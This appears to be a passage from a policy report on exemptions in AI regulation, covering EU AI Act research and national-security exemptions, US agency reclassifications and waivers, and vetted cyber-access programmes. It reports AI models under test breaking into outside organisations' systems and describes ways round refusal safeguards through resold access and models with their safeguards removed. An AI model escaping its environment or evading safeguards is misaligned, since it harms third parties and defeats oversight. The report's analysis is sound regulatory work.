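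The 17 instances are only potential violations, and some may involve a defective audit instead of a missing one, so they are not a good estimate of how many employers wrongly judged themselves exempt. The gap between 17 and one is more informative, because it suggests that the city missed problems a second reviewer could find. Neither reviewer could easily find an employer that used a tool without disclosing it.

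Employers that do publish an audit also have some control over its contents. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to examine the tool and what evidence to collect. The employer can leave out some historical data if it discloses the omission.

The New York City Council has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026). If the researchers ask employers about every tool they use, including those the employers consider exempt, the study could help show how many tools escape the audit requirement.

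### Software that only assists a decision

Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act gives companies a similar choice, for example when a system only prepares material for a person to assess. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, has criticised the act for relying too heavily on companies to assess themselves.

The exemption is sensible because, without it, a firm that sold software for removing duplicate job applications would need a risk management system and a conformity assessment. If the firm had to apply to a regulator for the exemption instead of judging itself exempt, its harmless product would wait in the same queue as dangerous ones.

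But software can largely determine a decision that it only assists. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and a program summarises each application in three sentences. The recruiter makes every decision, but if a summary omits an applicant's best qualification, the recruiter may never learn of it. Article 6(3) does not exempt systems that profile people, so most software that scores candidates should not qualify for the exemption, but the provider of the summarising program could argue that a summary is not a profile.

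Nobody can yet measure how often companies interpret Article 6(3) too broadly, because the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. The July 2026 amendments simplified registration for exempted systems, and FEDIL, an industry federation, lists the "reduced registration burdens" among the benefits for business. But the shorter entries give outsiders less information for questioning a provider's reasoning.

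The European Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems may matter more, because clear examples would leave a provider less room to choose a convenient interpretation. The guidelines came out at about the same time as the amendments, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments also eased some requirements for smaller businesses. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text includes small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm, among those the act's support measures should favour. This relief is much easier to police than Article 6(3). It mostly lightens duties without taking a dangerous system out of the high-risk class, and a regulator can check a company's size in its accounts.

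American agencies have already encountered the argument that software only assists. Under Vought's 2025 memo, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. AI used to decide on federal employment is presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can conclude otherwise. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants usually falls outside the category. Alder (2026) explains in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* that OPM's view depends on an official independently reviewing the data, evaluating the reasoning and adopting the result.

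OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies had too often assumed that every use of AI in hiring was high-impact. If he is right, cautious agencies were testing and monitoring tools that did not need it, or avoiding useful tools. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool could assess and recommend a candidate, strongly influence the outcome, and still be exempt from the safeguards.

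OPM's condition is demanding as written, but a busy office has a strong reason to review less than it requires, because an official who reviews all the data behind every recommendation saves little time by using the tool. An outsider cannot see how carefully the official read the file.

### Staying just below a limit

Numerical limits leave less room for interpretation, but companies can plan models to stay below them. The EU's limit for systemic-risk models, for example, is 10²⁵ training operations. A common rule of thumb is to estimate a model's total as six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

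| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

A developer could stay below the limit by training on two trillion fewer tokens, which would probably reduce performance slightly. It could also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, though the total would then depend on whether the regulator counts the large model's computing. Or it could let the model do more computing each time it answers a question, which doesn't count as training.

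The EU limit is only a presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below it if the model is comparably capable, so a company gains less by stopping at 9 × 10²⁴. Leading companies probably have little interest in stopping there, because a training run that small would leave them well behind their competitors. The temptation is greater for a company whose models would end up near the limit anyway.

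California's $500 million revenue limit includes affiliates' revenue, so a company cannot get below it by moving sales to a subsidiary. But the limit applies to revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer near it could delay a large contract from December to January. A fast-growing developer can avoid the heavier duties for a time without delaying contracts. If its revenue was $450 million in 2026 and reaches $3 billion in 2027, those duties do not apply to it until the end of 2027. A laboratory with billions in investment and nothing to sell could avoid them for longer.

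Nobody appears to have shown that an AI developer deliberately stayed below any of these limits. That is weak evidence of good behaviour, because a developer that stays below a limit usually doesn't have to tell anyone how close it came.

One way to look for avoidance would be to plot the training compute of every large model. If a dozen models fell just below the 10²⁵ threshold and only one or two just above it, developers were probably staying under it deliberately. With so few large models, only a very strong pattern would mean much, and any single developer could still say that its budget had run out.

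### Reclassification or a waiver

US agencies have two ways to keep using AI that does not meet the requirements for high-impact systems. They can decide that it isn't high-impact, or their Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement.

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counted 445 high-impact uses in the official file and another 110 that the rules presume to be high-impact but agencies decided were not. Agencies therefore excused about one in five of these 555 uses.

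The share at the Department of Homeland Security was much higher. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the department listed 51 active uses as high-impact and excused another 46, or 47% of the two groups together. One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department said it excused ELITE because the tool only produces address data, which is not a principal basis for any decision with significant effects. But an address can determine whom officers find, even though it doesn't establish that they may detain that person.

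Other decisions look more reasonable. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system. Software that helps staff draft emails probably doesn't need an appeals process. But FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that these changes appeared in updates posted around 3 April 2026, the deadline for agencies to meet the requirements or stop using the system. The deadline gave agencies a reason to reconsider even correct classifications.

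Homeland Security updated its own AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection excused a mobile identity tool for travellers that it had previously called high-impact. The agency gave no reason and erased the entries describing the tool's safeguards. The department did explain why it had downgraded a search tool for visa data, and it reclassified an airport screening tool as high-impact. It seems to have reviewed at least some systems seriously, but the public cannot tell whether the travellers' tool was one of them.

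An agency can also avoid the requirements by calling a system a pilot, provided that the trial is limited in scale and duration. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate reading tool back to pilot status, although Homeland Security had said the tool became operational in September 2025. The agency gave no reason for this change either.

Waivers are much rarer. FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention them, and a few listed them as an option but never used one. The only waiver it identified was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy waived an independent review of a tool that finds lessons in past documents. The department also classed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

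There may be others, because several departments had not updated their lists when FedScoop checked. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires agencies to report on waivers they have granted, so the office should be able to publish a total.

Waivers are probably rare because reclassifying a system is much easier, though agencies may also seldom need them. To grant a waiver, the Chief AI Officer must find in writing that a requirement would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. To reclassify a system, an official only has to conclude that its output is not a principal basis for a decision. Agencies are supposed to publish both kinds of decision with a justification, according to Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies*. The travellers' tool shows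 that an agency can leave the justification out.

Agencies also set different standards for their own waivers. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review. By contrast, a Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance (Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*).

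Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the officer could lift the ban with no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no expiry date. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy. That probably preserves the reporting rules for waivers under Vought's memo, but it offers less protection where the ban goes further than the law. An athlete could not get an exemption on such terms, because even a lenient TUE committee has to apply WADA's criteria and set an end date.

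### Vetted access to restricted models

Some exemptions free a user from an AI company's own safeguards. Companies train and filter their models to refuse requests that could help someone break into a computer. These refusals also obstruct security staff, who need to find weaknesses to fix them. A trusted access programme gives vetted users capabilities that the safeguards withhold from others. Like a TUE, it serves applicants with a legitimate need for something the rules normally forbid.

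OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who provided more proof, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI has since renamed the programme Daybreak.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass an identity check that includes government ID. They must also log in with a physical security key, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply. Organisations go through a separate process, in which OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities, the defensive work they want to do and the account they expect to use, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

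OpenAI reviews the requests itself, considering the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor favours large defenders. A volunteer who maintains one small piece of software may need the model as much as a bank does, but would find it harder to show a wide benefit.

An identity check proves who someone is and makes them easier to trace later, but it is little evidence of what they intend to do. A TUE committee can ask for laboratory results, whereas OpenAI often has to rely on the applicant's own account of their work. OpenAI also profits from selling access, so it has an interest in approving customers, although a serious attack by an approved user would damage its reputation. Athletes who are refused can appeal to an outside body, but security researchers turned down by a private company have no comparable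 right.

One advantage of the programme over a TUE is that its exemption can apply to a single request. According to OpenAI, users of its coding tool switch on "reduced refusals" when they need them, and for at least one model, requests sent by other software get the standard safeguards unless they include a particular setting. The company should therefore be able to pick out the requests made under the exemption and check them for misuse.

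Anthropic began more restrictively. In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, and withheld it from general release. A small group is easier to supervise than a large one, but the choice of members matters more, because defenders outside the group have to protect their systems without the model.

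Vetting works only if the approved person is the one who uses the model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with either cheap open models or "illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets other software send requests to a model, and a reseller lets customers use it through someone else's account.

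The NCSC did not say that the resold access came from trusted access programmes. Much of it may come from ordinary accounts, and the NCSC said that the tools gave attackers no new capability. Still, reselling access could undermine vetting. A physical key makes it harder to steal a member's login, but it cannot stop a dishonest member from running requests for someone else. An athlete cannot share her exemption as easily, because a rival who took her drug would fail his own drug test.

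Criminals also have less and less need to cheat the programmes. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading companies' models, and that underground markets sold models with their safeguards removed. As these alternatives improve, refusing an honest defender does more harm and prevents fewer attacks, because attackers can use other models.

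### What outsiders can find out

| Exemption | Who decides | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer | Audits that employers post | Tools that employers consider outside the law |
| Article 6(3), from December 2027 | The provider | A short entry in the EU database, except in policing, migration and border control | The full written assessment |
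| Computing and revenue limits | The developer | Estimates, or accounts if the company publishes them | How close an exempt company came to the limit, and why |
| Federal reclassification | The agency | The system, its new class and sometimes the reason | How officials use the output |
| Federal waivers | The agency's Chief AI Officer | The waiver, if the agency lists it | The evidence behind it |
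| Trusted access | The AI company | The criteria for admission | Members, refusals and misuse, unless the company discloses them |

Requiring an application does not by itself inform the public. OpenAI's applicants must give the company far more evidence than a federal agency needs to reclassify its own software. Yet outsiders know more about the agencies' decisions, because agencies must publish a list that includes the systems they have excused. Journalists could compare Homeland Security's January and July lists and see which safeguards had disappeared. Nobody outside OpenAI can make that comparison for its approvals unless the company releases the data.

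The federal lists still have large gaps. For each of eight safeguards, such as testing and independent review, AI Analytics found that agencies had left the entry blank for about 71% of high-impact uses. Only 16 of the 445 uses had an established appeals process. Agencies may have acted without filling in the entry, and some of the systems were not yet in operation. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact uses than any other agency, later filled in the entries for the 90 it had deployed. Even a complete list would include only what agencies chose to report.

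In both groups, misuse is harder to detect than use. State auditors in New York learned the extent of the potential violations only after they re-examined individual companies. With trusted access, the company can best detect misuse because it runs the model and can examine suspicious requests. Outsiders may learn of a failure only after an attack, and the victim will seldom know which model the attacker used or through whose account.

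## Is the research exemption being used to avoid AI rules?

There is little evidence so far that companies use the EU's research exemption to avoid AI rules. Yew and colleagues found few attempts to get round the AI Act by 2025, but most of the Act's duties had not started by then, and a company doesn't have to tell anyone that it considers its work research. It is also unclear where the exemption ends, a question that became urgent in summer 2026 after AI models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

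### The wording of Articles 2(6) and 2(8)

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models, together with their output, if scientific research and development is the only purpose for which a developer built them and put them into service. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activities that take place before a system or model reaches the market or enters service.

Each phrase in Article 2(6) narrows the research exemption. The system must be "specifically developed" for research, which probably excludes a general-purpose model that a laboratory later adapts, since its developer built it for many tasks. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that it is less clear whether a research-only system built by a laboratory around such a model qualifies. The system must also be "put into service" for research, meaning that the developer uses it or supplies it directly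 to its first user. The "sole purpose" requirement excludes a system that also has a commercial use. The act's preamble confirms that the act still covers any other AI system a scientist uses.

"Scientific research" is the hardest phrase to apply because the act doesn't define it. The preamble only distinguishes it from "product-oriented research". To clarify the difference, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also regulates scientific research less strictly than product development. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, Article 2(6) would exempt a small model that researchers train with a hidden objective to see whether auditors can find it, but not work on using a company's chips more efficiently.

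The analogy is weaker for size than for purpose. About 3,000 people signed the paper in which one team at CERN, the European physics laboratory, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, and that work was not product development. The EU's data protection law also counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific research, which would cover much more corporate work. Purpose can be unclear too, because a company might adopt a training method that its researchers developed out of curiosity.

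The exemption in Article 2(8) applies even to work with an entirely commercial purpose. A company may spend two years developing a hiring tool without any duty under the act, as long as the tool complies when the company releases it. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. To test a high-risk system this way, the developer must follow a testing plan and meet other conditions, or run the trial in a regulatory sandbox, where a public authority supervises it.

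### Four cases

Suppose a university department builds a program to mark school essays, which is a high-risk use. While the department tests the program on old essays, both exemptions apply. If it tests the program on real pupils, Article 2(8) no longer applies. The department might still claim Article 2(6), because only Article 2(8) excludes real-world tests. Yew and colleagues quote a warning that developers could exploit this by describing the use of a high-risk system as an experiment "in the wild". Once teachers use the program's marks for actual grades, the program has a purpose beyond research and neither exemption applies.

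Suppose a drug company's laboratory buys a general AI assistant to summarise papers. The assistant is not exempt, because its developer did not build it solely for science. This probably makes little difference to the laboratory, which would have few duties under the act. It is harder to say whether software sold only to scientists is exempt. Its sole purpose may well be scientific, but the seller places it on the market, and Article 2(6) mentions only putting systems into service.

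If a spin-off company later sells the university's essay-marking program, the exemption ends. The company must then document how the researchers chose the training data and designed the program, even though the researchers had no duty to keep records. If they kept none, the company may have to reconstruct the information or retrain the program. A developer that hopes to sell its work therefore has a good reason to prepare for the act during the research.

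A frontier model that a company uses only internally is the hardest of the four cases. AI companies often use their best models before releasing them, and Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before its public release. If a company uses an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for its successor, Article 2(6) probably doesn't apply, because the company is trying to build a better product. Article 2(8) stops applying once the company starts using the system, because that puts it into service. Pistillo therefore argues that the act could cover most internal use in the EU.

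However, the duties for general-purpose models apply when a provider places the model on the market, not when it puts the model into service. Pistillo connects the two through Recital 97, a passage in the preamble. Under that recital, a provider that builds its model into its own system and puts the system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market also include some use in internal processes.

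But Recital 97 also makes an exception to the model duties when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Weil, another law firm, answers "Generally, no" when asked whether the act applies to a general-purpose model used only internally. That seems right for a model that sorts a company's invoices, but it is much less convincing for one that writes the code of the company's next product, because that work is hard to describe as inessential to the product.

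Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the act. No court appears to have settled the matter, and both sides rely on the preamble, which is not binding. A company whose staff use the model only in California has a further defence, because the act defines "putting into service" as use in the EU.

### Work relabelled as research

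In 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal, Liane Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, asked whether its research exemption allows regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging one's affairs so that a lighter rule applies. Her abstract, in Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), criticises the proposal for ignoring the complexity of modern research, which often crosses disciplines and involves both public and private bodies. If a hospital, a university and a software company develop a diagnostic system together, the university may want a paper and the company a product, so it is hard to say what the system's sole purpose is.

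Yew and colleagues expect some companies to present commercial work as research. The gain is limited for a company that wants to sell the result, because it must comply on release. Relabelling is more useful to a company whose product is years away, or one that can profit from a model without selling it. American patent law offers a mildly reassuring precedent. It allows some experimental use of other people's inventions, and several defendants have tried and failed to use that exception to protect profitable activities.

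A company could also claim the exemption and never publish its results, or publish them without the code needed to repeat the work. Some scholars think this would be unfair, because the public gives up some protection in return for knowledge. But the act doesn't require anyone to publish, so the company would break no condition. Keeping results secret is an improper use of the exemption only if the exemption is partly meant to get knowledge shared, and the preamble is vague about this. It refers to supporting innovation, which a company can do in private, and to respecting the freedom of science.

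The charge with the most evidence concerns data. Yew and colleagues cite earlier work showing that datasets released only for research have ended up in commercial products, sometimes deliberately. They fear that a company could collect data under the research exemption and avoid looking closely at where it goes next. For high-risk products, the act's documentation rules provide some protection because the provider has to describe its training data, so it would have to disclose any use of research data or lie. Most other AI products have no such requirement.

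Developers might also disguise real-world tests as laboratory work. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, describes a hypothetical Belgian company that collects data at home and hires an Indian company to test its model on patients in India. In another example, a developer feeds small amounts of live data into a simulation and claims the whole test is simulated. The second method would be particularly hard to police because the act doesn't limit how much live data a simulation may contain.

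### Researchers who publish

Wernick and Meding (2026) make the opposite complaint in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, arguing that ordinary scientists could lose the exemption by doing what their field expects. Major AI conferences encourage authors to release their code and models, usually on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Offering a free download can still count as placing a system on the market, but the research exemption in Article 2(6) mentions only putting a system into service. A researcher who uploads a system for screening job applicants might therefore take on the duties of a commercial provider, including risk management for as long as the system exists. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million.

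An open licence would not solve the problem, since the act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones. Wernick and Meding think that if researchers at a company publish an early model from a project, the act could begin to apply to the whole project, even if the company intended to comply before selling anything.

The best reply is that a system reaches the market only through "commercial activity". EU guidance on product law excludes occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists, and a doctoral student who posts a model once looks more like a hobbyist than a manufacturer. Wernick and Meding answer that "commercial" must have a broad meaning because the act also protects fundamental rights and covers public authorities. This is a weak reason to apply the word to a student, because a public authority that uses its own system already comes under the act by putting the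 system into service, which requires no commercial activity.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so a researcher can also argue that a system intended for studying algorithms is not a hiring tool. Wernick and Meding accept that this argument could help, but not where the risks to health, safety or rights are obvious. They admit that regulators are unlikely to prioritise universities. They judge it more than 50% likely that the act will influence research, based on experience with data protection law.

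Still, researchers could suffer even if no regulator acts. A university's lawyers may advise against releasing a model because they can't rule out a fine, and other scientists then can't check the results. The effect is the same as if a regulator had wrongly refused an exemption. Wernick and Meding want the Commission to explain when academic publication triggers the act and whether a disclaimer limiting a model to research is valid. They also want research institutions to get the same concessions as small companies. When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in 2025, it acknowledged that both research exemptions need guidelines.

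The two complaints are about opposite problems. Although the exemption is meant to protect science, a scientist who publishes a model may lose it under Wernick and Meding's reading, while a company that keeps its model secret is more likely to retain it.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations (Fortune, 2026). The models were being tested in both cases. Foo reported on 31 July that the European Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

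Two days later the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the dangers that providers of systemic-risk models must address. These duties had applied since August 2025, but the break-ins happened before the AI Office could impose fines, which may give the companies another argument.

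The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins may have been separate, since later reports date them to October. On 14 October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced in Dublin that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and model monitoring. She did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named them.

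Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen had said a few days earlier that the questions covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

By 6 December the Commission had not announced a formal case. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organisations. If it opens a case and finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of yearly sales.

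Lawyers disagree about whether the act applies. Those who doubt it point out that both incidents happened during testing, which Article 2(8) exempts until a model reaches the market or enters service. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission may answer that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support, since it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of those models as well as from their sale and use. But a company could reply that Article 55 applies only once it has placed that model on the market.

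The answer may differ from one model to another. OpenAI wrote in its technical report, quoted by Andrš, that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". If OpenAI's staff were already using that model for other work, it may have been in service, in which case the exemption in Article 2(8) would no longer apply. If they had only tested it, the exemption is much more likely to apply. The AI Office can ask OpenAI which is true, but outsiders cannot easily find out.

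The exclusion of real-world testing probably doesn't apply here, even though the models reached real organisations. The act describes a real-world test as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and a model's escape from a simulation is not a planned trial. A court could still find that the reason for the exemption no longer held. Pistillo suggests that the law regulates scientific research lightly because controlled conditions limit the harm from an accident, and a test that reaches other companies' computers is not controlled in that sense, even if its organisers meant it to be.

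Even if the Commission loses, the case will not show that either company used research as a pretext. Article 2(8) is meant to allow testing a model before release, and both companies disclosed the incidents. The incidents are better evidence of a gap in the rule. Its drafters assumed that a model could do little harm to outsiders before release, which is no longer true of the most capable models.

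### How a court judged Japan's whaling

The most useful precedent for judging a research claim comes from Japan's research whaling. The international whaling convention lets a government give its own nationals permits to kill whales for scientific research, so the country that wants the exemption also grants it. Australia challenged Japan's Antarctic programme at the International Court of Justice, which ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014).

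The judges held that the answer could not depend only on Japan's own view of its programme. They asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable for achieving its stated scientific aims, and did not try to discover what Japanese officials privately wanted.

Japan had planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks each season. It killed no humpbacks, very few fin whales and far fewer minke whales than planned, yet it kept the same research aims, some of which depended on comparing the species. It had also given little thought to non-lethal methods. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of them. The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

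A regulator could examine an AI laboratory's claim in a similar way, by asking what question a model was meant to answer, whether the answer required a model of that size, and whether product teams were using it. Pistillo mentions a model that OpenAI patterned after the outdated GPT-2 so that researchers could follow its internal computations. That model would pass easily. A company would find its claim much harder to justify if it trained a model as large as its main product, gave it to all its engineers and produced no findings. Like the court, the regulator could treat a lack of publications as evidence about the purpose, not as an offence in itself.

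The judges had much better information than an AI regulator is likely to have. Governments must submit proposed whaling permits for scientific review, so the court could compare Japan's research plan with years of catch figures. The AI Act doesn't require a laboratory to write down its research plan or send it to anyone before claiming the exemption.

The judgment also had a limited effect on Japan. It covered one programme, and in 2015 Japan began another in the Antarctic, with a smaller target of 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 Japan left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

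## Can a national security exemption be checked?

An independent reviewer can check a national security claim without making its secrets public, but the main AI laws do not require such a review. A supplier or security agency that relies on the exemption in the EU's AI Act does not have to tell a regulator. The EU's highest court has refused to treat a government's claim of national security as conclusive, much as the judges in the whaling case refused to rely on Japan's own view of its research. But that ruling concerned phone and internet records and may not narrow the AI Act's exemption.

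### What "exclusively" means

Article 2(3) exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation does the work, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. A private contractor that analyses satellite images for an army is therefore exempt on the same terms as the army. A defence ministry that uses software to choose civilian office staff probably isn't exempt, because that use is hardly exclusively military.

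The exemption also covers some AI that nobody sells in the EU. According to a Commission text on EU Monitor, it extends to output used in the EU exclusively for national security. A European intelligence agency could therefore rely on a report that an exempt system produced abroad.

Because the act exempts a system only "in so far" as its purpose qualifies, the same program can be exempt in one use and covered in another. Suppose an army buys software that picks out faces in drone footage. The act does not apply while the army uses it only for reconnaissance. If the police borrow it for a weekend to look for suspects at a demonstration, the act applies to that use. According to Recital 24, in the act's preamble, the act covers any use outside the exempt purposes, such as law enforcement, whether "temporarily or permanently".

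In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) expect that a repurposed military system would often be high-risk, and they doubt that anyone can guarantee it would comply. One difficulty is that the act did not require the developer to document the training data or test for bias while the system was exempt. The police would have to get that information afterwards from a supplier that may not have it or may not be allowed to share it.

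A supplier that sells the same system to intelligence agencies and to police must comply with the AI Act from the start. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, concludes that such suppliers will have to build at least two systems, one that complies and one that doesn't. That seems too strong, since a single compliant system could serve both customers. A second version is only worth building if the safeguards are expensive or hinder the agency's work. Vogiatzoglou accepts that avoiding the act this way might not be profitable.

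The line between national security and ordinary public security is harder to draw. The EU's Court of Justice has defined national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism. EU law describes public security in much the same terms. The court distinguishes threats to national security, which are serious and either present or foreseeable, from the general and permanent risk to public security. A supplier can't easily apply this test when it puts a product on sale, because the same software may be used to search messages for a bomb plot one month and for drug dealers the next.

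### How other exemptions compare

| Rules | What they exempt | What limits the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | The act covers any other use |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Activities related to protecting national security interests, and national defence | Existing human rights law still applies |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI developed or used solely for defence or security | A presidential decree specifies what qualifies |
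| US memo on federal AI | National security systems | The legal definition leaves out routine administration |

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its AI convention has the loosest wording of the four, because an activity can be "related to" national security without serving it exclusively. Constantino and van der Linden note that a December 2023 draft exempted only "essential" security interests, but the final text dropped that word. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the result a "blanket exemption".

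The Council of Europe (2024) points out in its explanatory report on the AI convention that security work which interferes with human rights must still have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The convention also covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake. But governments already had these human rights duties, so the convention itself adds little protection against a security agency's use of AI. To enforce those duties in court, a person also has to find out that the agency used AI on them.

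South Korea's act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Two civil society groups, APC and Jinbonet (2025), call its security exemption problematic. They report that a parliamentary committee added it when merging 19 bills into one, after only two subcommittee meetings on the bills. Still, the Korean exemption could be easier to check than the EU's because, according to a summary by National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, it covers only the purposes that a decree specifies. A supplier can't choose its own definition of security, although the government may write a broad one into the decree.

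The American exclusion depends on the type of system. Federal law defines a national security system mainly by its function, such as intelligence work, military command or the control of a weapon, and leaves out routine business such as payroll. This is more precise than the phrase "national security purposes", but the agency still applies the definition itself. Vought's memo does not require it to report the result, although it does require agencies to report waivers for civilian AI.

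### Whether the exemption has to be so wide

Governments give three main reasons for a wide exemption: the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, other laws already exist, and secrecy is needed. Constantino and van der Linden suspect that the Commission wanted to avoid a legal challenge from governments that thought the EU had no power to regulate their intelligence agencies.

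The treaties probably don't require an exemption this broad. In October 2020, in a case brought by the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net and others, the Court of Justice considered laws that made telecoms companies keep records of their customers' communications. It held that a national security purpose alone does not exempt a government's actions from EU law. Vogiatzoglou explains that the court distinguished what a state does by itself, which can fall outside EU law, from duties it imposes on private companies, which do not.

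The court still allowed governments to order mass retention of these records when they face a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable. The order must be limited in time, and a court or an independent body must be able to review it and make a binding decision. The reviewer must check that the threat exists.

Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with this case law because it exempts private companies as well as the state. One weakness of this argument is that the court was interpreting a directive that already regulated telecoms companies, whereas the EU's legislators chose to leave security AI out of the AI Act. Legislators are generally free to regulate less than the treaties allow. The ruling is probably more useful against a government that stretches the meaning of "national security" to cover border control than against the exemption as a whole.

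EU data protection law also fills part of the gap. Vogiatzoglou notes that it still applies if a private company or the police first collected the personal data that a security agency's AI uses. The law would not cover a system that handles no personal data, such as one that tracks warships.

The second reason for a wide exemption is that other laws already govern armies and intelligence services. A 2017 Dutch act, for example, requires the country's intelligence services to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms. Constantino and van der Linden think these duties may be much the same as the AI Act's, which would make a second set redundant, but they doubt that every member state has equally good rules. In war, the Geneva Conventions apply whether or not an army uses AI, but courts usually enforce them years after a violation, if at all.

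Secrecy is the best of the three reasons, because a public entry describing an agency's surveillance software would help its targets avoid it. But the details can be kept confidential without giving up review. The AI Act already makes this compromise for the police, whose systems are registered in a non-public section of the EU database.

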